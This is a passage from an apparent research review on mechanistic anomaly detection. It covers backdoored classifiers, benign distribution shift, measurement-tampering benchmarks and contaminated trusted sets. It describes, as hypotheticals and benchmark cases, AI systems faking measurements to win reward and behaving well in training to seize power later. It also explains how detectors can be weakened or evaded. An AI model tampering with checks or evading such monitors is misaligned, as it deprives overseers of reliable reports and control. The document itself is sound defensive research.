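Adding the unlabeled data never lowered the AUROC in these 19 comparisons, but most of the benefit came from a few tasks. Sentiment and NLI account for about 90% of the gain on Mistral, and sentiment alone accounts for half of the gain on Llama. Arithmetic left almost no room for improvement because the trusted-only detector was already perfect or nearly perfect. Neither detector worked well on SciQ, where the usual answer also reversed between easy and hard questions.

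The size of the gain on Mistral depends on which trusted-only result is the baseline. Johnston and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance, while the earlier update reported 0.871. With their figure as the baseline, the gain from the unlabeled data would be 0.120 instead of 0.065.

The sentiment task shows how the pool can help when anomalies are hard to see. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations along the directions in which they varied most, normal and anomalous inputs did not separate in a middle layer and separated only a little in a late one. Quantum entropy can still succeed in such a case because it uses directions in which the pool varies more than the trusted set, even if those directions contribute little to the total variation. Combining layers also helped, raising the score's AUROC on sentiment from an average of 0.746 for single layers to 0.975.

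The same comparison is possible for attribution features, where both scores cover all ten tasks:

| Features (Mistral) | Mahalanobis, trusted only | Quantum entropy, with pool |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution, principal components | 0.661 | 0.840 |
| Attribution, mean ablation, layers joined | 0.755 | 0.791 |
| Probe-based, mean ablation, layers joined | 0.837 | 0.864 |
| Probe-based, mean ablation, separate layers | 0.848 | 0.860 |

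The unlabeled pool helped in every row, but a better score that uses only trusted data could help as much. With attribution features based on principal components, the local outlier factor reached 0.852 without a pool, higher than any quantum entropy result on attribution features. With probe-based features, the best result was 0.864 with the pool and 0.853 without it.

The questions on which Alice and Bob agree are the closest to the problem mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to solve, because the answer doesn't show which rule the model used. On Mistral's activations, the unlabeled pool raised the mean AUROC on these questions from 0.866 to 0.926. Where Alice and Bob disagree, it raised the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.964.

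A high AUROC does not prove that a detector found the faulty rule. Mistral barely learned Bob's rule for modular addition, yet both detectors separated his prompts from Alice's perfectly. They probably responded to some other difference between the prompts, such as the kind of name. The risk is greater for detectors that use the pool, because it contains Bob-like names that the trusted set lacks. Some of the pool's benefit on other tasks could also come from such differences.

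### Results on backdoored image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues took image classifiers with ready-made backdoors from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark. They tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on each of three other datasets, a total of 25 combinations. The triggers include a faint second image blended into the picture and a slight warping of the picture.

They report the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which rewards a defence for stopping attacks and penalises it for harming normal performance. If *a* is the fall in the attack's success rate and *c* is the fall in accuracy on clean images,

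DER = (max(0, *a*) − max(0, *c*) + 1)/2.

For a detector, flagging a triggered image counts as stopping the attack, and flagging a clean image counts as an error. Suppose an attack succeeds on 98% of triggered images and the model classifies 92% of clean images correctly. If a detector flags 90% of the triggered images and 5% of the clean ones, regardless of how the model classifies them, the attack's success rate falls by 88.2 percentage points and accuracy falls by 4.6. The rating is (0.882 − 0.046 + 1)/2, or about 0.92, compared with 0.5 for a detector that flags nothing.

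The table shows average ratings when 5% of the model's training data was poisoned. The first row is the clustering method, which compares test images with one another and with trusted images. The next three rows are versions of the trusted-only score from functional attribution. STRIP, the best of seven existing defences in the comparison, blends each input with clean images and measures how uncertain the model's predictions become.

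| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet | All 25 tests | Lowest single test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, with pool | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.972 | 0.879 |
| Class-based concordance | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.914 | 0.928 | 0.765 |
| Class-based correlation | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.899 | 0.831 | 0.910 | 0.500 |
| Mean correlation | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.784 | 0.890 | 0.500 |
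| STRIP | 0.780 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.833 | 0.500 |

Clustering beat class-based concordance, the trusted-only score with the best average, in 22 of the 25 tests. The three exceptions all involved WaNet, the warping attack. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, clustering had a rating of 0.907, compared with 0.908 for concordance and 0.913 for class-based correlation.

Much of the pool's advantage was consistency, since each trusted-only score did well on some attacks and badly on others. Choosing the best of the three for each test would give an average of 0.954, only 0.019 below clustering. Half of that gap comes from one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, where clustering scored 0.998 and two of the trusted-only scores did no better than flagging nothing. But a defender can't choose this way without labeled anomalies, so the 0.044 gap between clustering and concordance is more realistic.

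When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the averages fell to 0.70 for clustering, 0.63 for the best trusted-only score and 0.59 for the best existing defence. Weaker attacks may explain part of this fall, because the rating cannot exceed 0.5 plus half the attack's original success rate. If a backdoor worked on only 40% of triggered images, even a perfect detector would score 0.70.

Keenan and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect images unlike those a classifier was trained on. Their benchmark divides these into "near" images, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones, which do not. For this test they measured how much a small change in the weights alters the model's whole output distribution, instead of the loss on its predicted class.

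| Normal dataset | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, trusted only | AUROC, with pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.904 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.797 | 0.769 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.811 | 0.862 |

Clustering improved detection of far images but slightly worsened detection of near ones. This may be because the model processes near images much like normal ones, so they mix with normal images on the map instead of forming their own group.

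Keenan and colleagues used only the trusted-only score in their tests of backdoored language models. Its AUROC was between 0.982 and 1.000 in all eight tests, so unlabeled data could have added little. They did apply clustering to a quirky addition model, using trusted and test questions of the same difficulty, and it separated Bob's statements from Alice's perfectly. Johnston and colleagues' trusted-only detectors also achieved perfect separation on addition, even with hard test questions and new names.

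### Conditions that favoured the pool

Both Johnston and colleagues and Keenan and colleagues scored the inputs in the unlabeled pool itself. The detectors had no anomaly labels, so they weren't told which inputs were anomalous, but the pool was guaranteed to contain exactly the anomalies they had to find. The results therefore apply to sorting a log that a company has already collected, not to scoring later inputs.

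The pools also contained an unusually large share of anomalies. In Keenan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, 4,500 of the 9,500 test images had a trigger, so π was about 47%. On the other three datasets it was close to 50%. These shares were the same at every poisoning rate. With 0.1% poisoning, the model had few chances to learn the backdoor, but backdoored inputs still made up about half of the pool, so the tests don't cover deployments where such inputs are rare. Johnston and colleagues note that anomalies were not rare in their data either.

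A lower π could remove much of the benefit. In the earlier example with 100 measurements and a pool of 10,000, a π of 1% would be slightly too low for quantum entropy to start finding the anomalies' shared direction. Clustering would have a similar problem. With 5,000 clean images and a π of 0.1%, there would be only five anomalies, hardly enough to form a visible group.

Blanchard and colleagues found that unlabeled data helped on most datasets when 50% of it was anomalous, but on fewer than half when 10% was. The neural-network comparisons used a proportion of anomalies close to the one at which unlabeled data had helped most in those experiments.

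The anomalies in each test were also all of one kind. EleutherAI points out that Bob has a single unusual strategy, which plausibly corresponds to a single anomalous mechanism and so may make the problem easier for detectors that use a pool. Each BackdoorBench model likewise had one backdoor. Keenan and colleagues mapped a language model with two backdoors, but two large groups of anomalies are much easier to cluster than many small ones.

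### Thresholds chosen in hindsight

Keenan and colleagues gave each detector the threshold that produced its highest rating on the test data. A defender could not find this threshold without knowing which test images had triggers. This choice helps detectors with and without a pool of unlabeled data, so it is unclear whether it widens or narrows the gap between them. It also gives all of them an advantage over existing defences that repair the model, because those have no threshold to tune.

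Setting a threshold on held-out trusted inputs may be harder for clustering, because those inputs must be placed on the map but cannot also serve as references. It is unknown how much each method's rating would fall if its threshold were set this way.

Like AUROC, the rating does not depend on how rare anomalies are, so a detector can score well even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose a detector flags 95% of images with a trigger and 5% of clean ones. If the model is always right on clean images and the attack always works, the detector's rating is 0.95. But if only one image in 1,000 has a trigger, about 98% of the alarms are false.

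### A fairer comparison

Fitting the detector on a separate pool of untrusted data would make the comparison fairer. EleutherAI's data already include suitable inputs, namely easy questions for Alice that are not in the trusted set and easy questions for Bob. An experimenter could fit quantum entropy on the trusted set and a mixture of these questions, then score the hard test questions. The names in the test set would be new to the detector, so it would gain less from recognising particular names.

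The experimenter could then vary π by lowering the proportion of Bob's questions in the pool, for example from 50% to 10%, 1%, 0.1% and zero. A pool with 50 anomalies at a π of 0.1% needs 50,000 inputs, far more than the image experiments had. The test at zero would be a control. Any improvement there would have to come from the additional normal data, and any decline would be the harm from using a pool without anomalies.

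Each detector would also need a threshold fixed before being run on the test set. For example, with 999 held-out trusted inputs, the experimenter could flag test inputs with a conformal p-value of at most 1%, then report the share of anomalies caught and the actual false positive rate. For quantum entropy, the trusted-only version would be Mahalanobis distance on the same features. For clustering, the trusted-only version could place each test input on a map of trusted inputs alone. This would separate the benefit of the map from the benefit of comparing test inputs with one another.

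Finally, the test set should include some kinds of anomaly that the pool lacks. A model with two backdoors, like the one Keenan and colleagues built, would suffice for a first test. The pool would contain inputs with one trigger, and the test set would contain inputs with either trigger. If the pool made the backdoor it contained easier to detect but the other one harder, a single AUROC for both could hide the loss.

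## What happens when normal deployment data differs from the trusted set?

People can vet easy cases more reliably than hard ones, so a trusted set is usually easier than the inputs a model receives in deployment. For example, a company can check every line of a short program, but it wants the model for long programs that nobody has time to check. Benign shift is therefore usual, but the theorem behind the pool-based methods and the false-positive guarantees of both settings assume there is none.

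Training can cause benign shift too. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a developer who trains an AI to imitate human demonstrations and then trains it with reinforcement learning. People understand the AI's actions well enough to rule out cheating before the reinforcement learning, but afterwards its behaviour may be hard to understand, whether or not it cheats.

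### How shift misleads each detector

A detector fitted on trusted data alone flags whatever is rare in the trusted set. Suppose it flags 5% of trusted inputs, including every input on a harmless topic that makes up 4% of the set. If that topic grows to 20% of normal deployment inputs, the false positive rate rises to about 21%. If the trusted set lacks the topic altogether, the detector may flag every input on it, even if its threshold is set to flag almost no trusted inputs.

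With an unlabeled pool, shift changes the ranking itself. Let *q*₀(*x*) be the density of normal deployment inputs, which the theorem took to be the same as the trusted density *h*₀(*x*). The pool's density is now (1 − π)*q*₀(*x*) + π*h*₁(*x*), so a trusted-against-untrusted classifier ranks inputs by

*h*ᵤ(*x*)/*h*₀(*x*) = (1 − π) · *q*₀(*x*)/*h*₀(*x*) + π · *h*₁(*x*)/*h*₀(*x*).

The first term is constant when there is no shift, because *q*₀/*h*₀ is then 1 everywhere. Shift makes this term vary, and it has more weight than the second term whenever π is below one half.

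Suppose π is 0.01 and a harmless topic is five times as common in normal deployment data as in the trusted set. An input on that topic scores 0.99 × 5, or about 5. An anomaly with a likelihood ratio *h*₁/*h*₀ of 100, in a region where normal inputs are as common as in the trusted set, scores 0.99 + 0.01 × 100, or about 2. The classifier therefore ranks the harmless input as more suspicious than the anomaly.

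| π | Score of the harmless topic | Score of the anomaly | Likelihood ratio an anomaly needs to match the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 50.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 10.9 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 4.95 | 1.99 | 396 |
| 0.001 | 4.995 | 1.099 | 3,996 |

This problem would not show up in a test where half the pool is anomalous, as in Keenan and colleagues' image experiments. More data would not solve it, because the formula describes the classifier's ideal output.

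Shift also distorts the estimate of π. If the pool contains no anomalies, the first detector above flags 5% of trusted inputs and 20.8% of the pool, so the lower bound (*U* − *F*)/(1 − *F*) implies that at least 16.7% of the pool is anomalous. AdaDetect's limit on false discoveries also fails, because normal test inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration inputs.

If a user can sort inputs by topic, comparing the untrusted pool with the trusted set within each topic removes the effect of differences in how common each topic is. This doesn't help with topics missing from the trusted set, or with hard questions when the trusted set has only easy ones. A pool in which 10% of inputs come from a harmless new topic can have the same distribution of measurements as one in which those inputs are anomalies, so no method can distinguish the two cases using the measurements alone.

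### An easy-to-hard test

Some detectors fitted on easy cases also work on hard ones. Mallen and colleagues fitted their detectors on Alice's easy questions, so Alice's and Bob's hard questions both differed from the trusted set in difficulty.

They trained a probe at each layer to predict whether Alice would label a statement true, and joined the probes' outputs into one short vector per question. They then fitted a Gaussian to these vectors, rather than to raw activations, for Alice's easy questions and scored the hard ones by Mahalanobis distance.

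They tried seven kinds of probe on 11 tasks, with mean AUROCs from 0.90 to 0.95. One of the two best kinds, linear discriminant analysis, averaged 0.999 on the eight tasks where the models behaved clearly differently for Bob. On the other three, it scored 0.88 (capital cities), 0.83 (SciQ) and 0.79 (authors). A twelfth task, on city populations, was left out because all its easy questions had the same answer.

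The choice of features may explain part of this success. A probe reduces thousands of activations to one number about truth, which discards much of the other variation between easy and hard questions. The names in the prompts may also contribute.

The AUROC also doesn't measure how hard it is to choose a threshold from trusted data. Suppose easy trusted questions score between 1 and 4, Alice's hard questions between 6 and 9, and Bob's hard questions between 10 and 14. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but a threshold at the highest trusted score flags every hard question, including Alice's. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult when the detector has seen only easy examples and should treat truthful hard ones as normal.

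In another experiment, Mallen and colleagues found that two of their probes performed worse when untrusted data was added. These probes search for a representation of truth without using labels, so they can be fitted on any question. When fitted only on Alice's easy examples, each recovered 54% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance on Bob's hard questions. They recovered 15% and 36% when fitted on all the examples. This experiment measured how well a probe finds correct answers, so it is only indirect evidence about anomaly detection.

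### When the usual answer reverses

Johnston and colleagues accidentally encountered a much more extreme shift. In SciQ, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test questions. The population task asks whether a city has more than 30,000 people, so the answers to Alice's easy questions, which were about larger cities, were all "true", and the answers to her hard test questions were all "false".

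They kept both tasks to see how the detectors would perform on them. The table omits SciQ for Llama because that model never learned to treat Bob differently on that task. Scores combine all layers, except for the two Gaussian methods, which use layer 19.

| Detector | Uses the pool | Mistral, SciQ | Mistral, population | Llama, population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy, activations | yes | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
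| Likelihood ratio of two Gaussians | yes | 0.396 | 0.955 | – |
| Gaussian mixture | yes | 0.396 | 0.956 | – |
| Local outlier factor, activations | no | 0.619 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Local outlier factor, attribution | no | 0.642 | 0.909 | 0.479 |
| Local outlier factor, probe-based | no | 0.457 | 0.978 | 0.484 |

On SciQ, using the pool gave no advantage over the best trusted-only detector, and both methods that fit a Gaussian to the pool did worse than chance. But an equally complete reversal did little harm on Mistral's population task. On Llama's population task, both trusted-only detectors and those that used the pool stayed near chance, even though Llama had learned Bob's behaviour.

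Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, relative to the overall spread. Detectors seldom did badly on other tasks when this separation was large, but SciQ was also unusual in that detection was poor despite a large separation. Johnston and colleagues suggest this may be partly due to the reversed answers.

Bob's rule of accepting any answer that appears in the accompanying passage may explain the scores below chance. When this rule leads him to say "yes" to a hard question, his reply matches the usual reply in the trusted set, while Alice's correct "no" does not. Bob's inputs could then look more normal than hers. Neither task has a version without the reversal, so it is unclear how much of the poor performance the shift caused.

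### Redundant measurements as extra information

A detector cannot distinguish novelty from misconduct using the two datasets alone, so it needs more information. Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, look for this information in redundant measurements of the same outcome. They study measurement tampering, in which an AI manipulates several measurements to make the result look good. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes tests might interfere with the tests instead of fixing the code.

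An honest plan in an unfamiliar situation may look new, but it should not make the measurements inconsistent with each other. Suppose two cameras watch the diamond. If an AI tries to protect the diamond and fails, both cameras show an empty vault. If an AI tries to fake the footage but manages to fake only one camera's, the cameras show different things.

Each input in the benchmark is a text that describes a situation, with several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden true outcome. In the trusted set, the measurements all match the outcome. The untrusted set is more varied and harder. When every measurement is positive, the input is a "real positive" if the desired outcome occurred and a "fake positive" if it did not. Fake positives are anomalies, while real positives are normal inputs that may still look unlike anything in the trusted set.

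| Dataset | Trusted inputs | Measurements | Example of a fake positive | Fakes among all-positive untrusted training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Python code built from 29 easy action templates | the vault's greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed contents | code removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and alters the functions that report shine and contents | 20% |
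| Generated stories | simple stories in plain English about an AI with a profit target | what an auditor finds on the bank's website, by phone and in transaction records | the AI forges the website, the calls and the records | 45% |
| Text properties | editing instructions without lookalike edits | whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and film references | the rule in question does not apply, but other rules add similar content | 9% |
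| Function correctness | functions of at most four lines | results of 5 to 10 test cases | a function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and every test adds a number to itself | 11% |

Each of the vault dataset's eight versions has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training inputs. The untrusted inputs also draw on 76 harder templates, some of which tamper with the measurements. The stories dataset has only 3,825 training examples, 11% of them trusted. GPT-4 wrote the stories and supplied the auditor's findings and the true outcome.

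Roger and colleagues deliberately included benign shift in the stories. In the untrusted stories, the AI often earns its money in ways that sound like tampering, such as hacking or forgery. In some, outsiders try to make the auditor believe the AI missed its target. A detector that flags any mention of deception would therefore raise many false alarms.

The vault test data leave out one difficult kind of normal input: cases where the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even if the diamond were missing. These cases make up half of the generated data. Roger and colleagues exclude them because a detector of missing diamonds and a detector of tampering would disagree about them, yet either detector could remove the incentive to tamper.

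### How the methods use untrusted data

On the trusted set, "the diamond is there" and "every measurement is positive" are true of exactly the same inputs. A classifier trained only on that set could learn either one, and more trusted examples of the same kind would not determine which it learns. Roger and colleagues used such a classifier as a baseline.

For most of their other methods, they first trained a language model to predict every measurement on trusted and untrusted inputs. To predict the measurements well, the model may have to infer what really happened, which a probe on its activations might then recover.

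The dirtiness probe is a classifier that learns to distinguish trusted inputs from untrusted ones, using only inputs whose measurements are all positive. It works if fake positives are stranger than real ones. The density ratio shows its weakness. Its anomaly share, given in the last column of the table, was well above what a developer might expect from rare misconduct.

The second probe is trained to detect evidence of tampering by distinguishing the trusted set from untrusted inputs on which the measurements disagree. Training leaves out all other untrusted inputs. Disagreement serves as a rough label for attempted tampering, in the hope that the probe will also recognise attempts that falsified every measurement.

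This probe can still pick up differences in difficulty, because the disagreeing inputs all come from the harder set. Roger and colleagues tried adding untrusted inputs with all-negative measurements to the normal side, which gives the probe more examples without successful tampering. This version worked about as well as the original probe on the vault data but not on the stories. Adding untrusted all-positive inputs there did not work, because some of them were fakes.

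Another method, probing after concept erasure, is meant to keep the probe from learning to predict the measurements. It removes the direction in the activations that separates untrusted inputs whose measurements are all positive from the rest, then trains a probe on the trusted set. Exclusion fine-tuning instead retrains the whole model to predict whether all measurements are positive, but leaves out the untrusted inputs with all-positive measurements. The model might then associate this prediction with the real outcome but not with signs of tampering.

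### Results on the benchmark

Roger and colleagues measured how well each method told real positives from fake ones. On the vault data, the AUROC was 0.93 for the evidence probe, 0.91 for the dirtiness probe and 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning. These three methods and concept erasure all beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how the methods compare with a probe trained on the true outcomes. Its results section describes every method as far below that probe, but its summary table describes four as close to it.

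On the stories, the evidence probe did best, followed by the dirtiness probe and concept erasure. Exclusion fine-tuning failed. Probes fitted on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so the signal they had learned from easy stories was reversed on hard ones. Untrusted data clearly helped here under benign shift.

The evidence and dirtiness probes also beat the baselines on text properties, but did much worse than a probe trained on true outcomes. No method beat the baselines on function correctness. Roger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the task's difficulty, since even a fairly large code model predicted the test results poorly.

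In both of these datasets, measurements can also disagree without any tampering. A program with an innocent mistake may pass some tests and fail others, so disagreement is weak evidence of tampering. The evidence probe thus did best where its assumption was most plausible, although differences in task difficulty could also explain this.

An easier version of the stories gives some idea of how much benign shift matters. It has a broader trusted set, honest plans that seldom sound like tampering, and no interfering outsiders. As far as Roger and colleagues could measure, the evidence probe and the dirtiness probe both solved it completely. The result does not show which change made the difference, because the easier version combines all three.

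Roger and colleagues also used the vault data to test the detectors on unfamiliar actions. They left a quarter of the hard templates out of each version, then built test inputs from only those templates. Performance was similar to that on familiar templates, which suggests that the detectors had not just memorised particular actions, although the same people wrote all the templates.

They also set a threshold without relying on easy trusted inputs. They modelled the scores of all-positive vault inputs as a mixture of two Gaussians, treated the lower one as the fakes and chose a threshold intended to miss 5% of them. The two probes actually missed 3.8% and 3.5%. This procedure needs unlabeled data with enough fakes to form a visible group. Roger and colleagues also point out that in real-world data, fake and genuine inputs might each form several groups.

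The evidence probe failed in another variant of the stories, which included statements about whether the auditor would find inconsistencies or evidence of tampering. The probe could learn to detect whether the auditor will notice something instead of whether someone is tampering. It would then miss successful tampering, which is the most important case to catch. Training the entire model from scratch to predict evidence of tampering worked much better in this variant, and some versions reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95.

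None of these tests involved an AI trying to evade the detector. An AI rewarded for consistent measurements has a reason to avoid partial tampering, and if it does, there would be few inputs with disagreeing measurements to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a model to tamper in a safer test environment.

### Later work

A follow-up from the same group, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, relates the benchmark to OpenAI's research on training strong models with labels from weaker ones. It argues that tampering detection is more likely to be solved than the general problem, but that solving it would be less valuable because it covers fewer cases.

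The quirky-model experiments kept the benchmark's division between easy trusted data and harder test data. They also made sure the models had learned the correct answers. Mallen and colleagues argue that this makes the setup a closer analogy to supervising capable models. However, the quirky datasets have no redundant measurements, so the results cannot show whether disagreement between measurements helps a detector cope with benign shift.

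### Within and beyond the trusted distribution

How much extra information a detector needs depends on whether people can vet the inputs it monitors. If they can, given enough effort, the problem is detection within the trusted distribution. A company could then vet a random sample of its ordinary traffic in detail and build a trusted set broad enough that it can flag everything outside it. The aim is to catch a rare but disastrous failure, and a false alarm only requires one more careful check, so trusted data alone may be enough.

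A detector used beyond the trusted distribution must generalize from vetted cases to cases that nobody can vet. If it flagged everything new, it would flag much of the work the company wanted the model to do. Investigators could not clear these false alarms, because they could not work out what had happened.

Examples of normal behaviour may not be enough to solve this harder problem. Suppose that in every trusted recording, an AI protects the diamond by locking doors. In deployment, a robber digs a tunnel and the AI floods it. Whether the diamond stayed put "for the usual reason" depends on how broadly that reason is described, and the trusted recordings fit both narrow and broad descriptions. Under a narrow description, the flood is an anomaly, and so is any other new defence. A description broad enough to include the flood might be that the AI did whatever served its goals, but that would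 also cover an AI that behaved well in training in order to gain power, then stole the diamond for the same purpose.

Redundant measurements narrow the choice if we assume that failed tampering makes the measurements disagree. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of tampering might leave no evidence even when they fail. An honest AI could also look like a tampering one if a robber attacks the cameras and the AI only partly succeeds in defending them, because the cameras would then disagree.

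Their second idea is that normal measurements agree because the model predicts them all from one internal estimate of whether the diamond is there. A detector could learn to recognise that estimate on trusted inputs and check that the model still uses it on harder ones. But the model might represent the diamond in an entirely different way on harder inputs, and the trusted set would then contain no example of the computation the detector needs to recognise.

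## What happens if the trusted set contains anomalies?

If some inputs in the trusted set are anomalous, a detector in either setting may learn to accept what it should flag. For a detector fitted on trusted data alone, the damage depends on the method and on whether those anomalies resemble the ones it must catch. If the detector also uses an unlabeled pool, the damage depends mainly on whether the trusted set has a smaller share of anomalies (the contamination rate, ε) than the pool does (π).

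### How anomalies get in

Reviewers who check only a model's outputs can let anomalies into the trusted set. They would accept Bob's inputs whenever his answer matches Alice's, and vault recordings in which an AI had falsified every measurement.

Attackers can also plant anomalies in the data defenders rely on. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) point out in *META-SIFT* that developers increasingly scrape training data from the internet or buy it from vendors. If every source is untrusted, defenders who need clean examples have to find them in a dataset that may be poisoned.

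Zeng and colleagues tested whether people can find poisoned data by inspecting it. They gave 48 experts from three data-labelling companies 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images each, 100 of them poisoned by one of 16 attacks. The experts missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only the labels, and 11% when it changed both labels and images. When the attack altered the images slightly but left the labels correct, they missed more than 86%, while random guessing would miss about 90%. They also rejected 9% of the clean images. At those error rates, inspecting a dataset with 10% of these subtly altered images would reduce their share only to about 9.5%. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so people might do better on larger ones.

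### Effects on detectors fitted on trusted data alone

A single anomaly in the trusted set can weaken a detector that counts unfamiliar sparse-autoencoder features, because every feature the anomaly activates becomes familiar. The local outlier factor tolerates a few anomalies. But if the trusted set contains more than *k* similar anomalies, the nearest neighbours of a new anomaly of the same kind may all be anomalies too. Its local outlier factor will then be close to 1, as it would be for a normal input.

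Anomalies in the trusted set make Mahalanobis distance less effective because they pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the variance in their direction. If a fraction ε of the trusted set consists of copies of one anomaly, the squared distance of another copy cannot exceed (1 − ε)/ε, however far it lies from the normal inputs. This limit is 19 when ε is 5%. An anomaly 30 standard deviations from the mean would then have a squared distance of about 19, compared with 900 for a clean trusted set. In a layer with 100 measurements, normal inputs have an average squared distance of about 100, so the anomaly would appear more normal than a typical normal input.

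Keenan and colleagues measured how a contaminated trusted set affects functional attribution, which flags an input if its losses correlate poorly with those of trusted inputs as the model's weights change. They used a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor triggered by a faint blended image, and put three kinds of unsuitable images in the trusted set. The table shows the AUROC of each trusted-only score.

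| Reference set | Mean correlation | Class-based correlation | Class-based concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| All images with strong random noise | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

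The class-based correlation score is the best of the three with a clean reference set but the worst with 5% same-trigger contamination. This may be because it uses the highest average correlation with any one class. If the contaminated images all belong to the attack's target class, that 5% of the reference set could make up about a third of the class.

In the earlier example of loss correlations, normal inputs correlated at 0.6 with one another, while backdoored inputs correlated at 0.5 with normal ones and at 0.9 with one another. With 5% contamination, a backdoored input's mean correlation rises to 0.52 and a normal input's falls to 0.595, so the gap shrinks but remains. If one-third of a class is backdoored, a backdoored input's mean correlation is 0.63, higher than the 0.6 of a normal input in a clean class.

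The test with a different trigger doesn't show what happens when the trusted set contains inputs that activate a second working backdoor. The images in that test carried the warping trigger of the WaNet attack, but the classifier had been trained with only the blended backdoor, so it probably processed them as slightly distorted ordinary pictures. Inputs that activate a second backdoor might do little harm to detection of the first but make the second harder to catch.

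The tests also concern contamination of the reference set. Anomalies in the separate sampling set, which the method uses to choose the weight changes, could cause a different problem. They would make the sampling loss depend on the backdoor too, so the loss would no longer be flat along the backdoor's directions in weight space, and the weights would move less in those directions.

Some other defences are much more fragile. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that finds poisoned images by their frequency patterns, using 100 clean images for reference. It caught 99.95% of poisoned images, but only 3.11% after one of the reference images was replaced with a poisoned one. The AUROC of a method for detecting backdoored models fell from 0.999 to 0.628 with 10 poisoned examples among 1,000. A method for removing backdoors normally cut the attack's success rate to 13%, but left it at 82% with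 8 poisoned examples among 1,000.

Ordinary image anomaly detectors fall between these extremes. In *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat*, Yoon, Sohn and colleagues (2021) treated one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the others as anomalous. The AUROC of a strong one-class detector fell from 0.921 to 0.836 as contamination, the share of anomalies in the training data, rose from zero to 10%. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports little change with up to 2% contamination on images of manufactured objects. There were too few anomalous images to test a higher rate.

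### Fewer false alarms, but more missed anomalies

Contamination also affects the alarm threshold. A conformal p-value compares a new input's score with the scores of held-out trusted inputs, so anomalies among those inputs distort it. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that this usually leads to too few alarms. A good detector gives the contaminating anomalies high scores, which raises the threshold that a new input's score must exceed.

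For example, suppose 1,000 calibration inputs include 30 anomalies, all of which score higher than every normal input. At a cutoff of 2%, the detector flags a new input only if at most 19 calibration inputs score at least as high, so the new input must score higher than at least 11 of the 30 anomalies. The detector will flag almost no normal inputs, but it will flag only about 65% (20 in 31) of new anomalies of the same kind, even though its scores separate anomalies from normal inputs perfectly.

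If a fraction ε of the calibration distribution is anomalous and a detector flags at most a fraction *α* of that distribution, it can catch at most *α*/ε of the anomalies that resemble the contaminating ones. With 1% contamination and a cutoff that flags 0.1%, the limit is 10%. Contamination therefore reduces detection most when a user wants very few false alarms.

Let *n*₀ and *n*₁ be the numbers of normal and anomalous calibration inputs, and *G* the expected share of the anomalous ones that score no higher than the threshold. Bashari and colleagues prove that the chance of flagging a normal input is at most

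*α* − (*n*₁/(*n*₀ + 1)) · (1 − *α* − *G*).

In the example, *G* is 11/30, so the bound is about 0.1% instead of the intended 2%.

The threshold is too low if anomalies tend to score lower than normal inputs. This happens when anomalies cluster in the middle of the normal range and the detector measures distance from the mean. *G* can then exceed 1 − *α*, and the false positive rate may rise above *α*. The formula limits this rise because *G* cannot exceed 1. With 30 anomalies among 1,000 calibration inputs, the bound rises only from 2% to 2.06%. The proof assumes that old and new normal inputs are independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't cover benign shift.

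Bashari and colleagues tested nine datasets, and the false positive rate was generally below the target. On six that used CIFAR-10 images as normal inputs, with a target of 1%, the false positive rate averaged 0.8% with 1% contamination and 0.4% with 5%. At 5% contamination, the detector caught only about half as many anomalies as it would have with a clean calibration set.

### How contamination changes the density ratio

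In the unlabeled-untrusted setting, a contaminated trusted set changes the ranking itself. The earlier argument assumed that the trusted density was *h*₀, the density of normal inputs. If a fraction ε of trusted inputs are anomalies with density *h*₁, the trusted density is (1 − ε)*h*₀ + ε*h*₁, while the pool's is still (1 − π)*h*₀ + π*h*₁. Writing *r* for the likelihood ratio *h*₁/*h*₀, the ratio of pool density to trusted density is

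(1 − π + π*r*)/(1 − ε + ε*r*).

The ratio's slope with respect to *r* is (π − ε)/(1 − ε + ε*r*)², which has the same sign as π − ε. The ratio therefore ranks inputs correctly if ε is less than π, gives every input the same score if ε equals π, and ranks inputs in reverse if ε is greater than π. The table shows the ratio when π is 0.1.

| Likelihood ratio *r* | Clean trusted set | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
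|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
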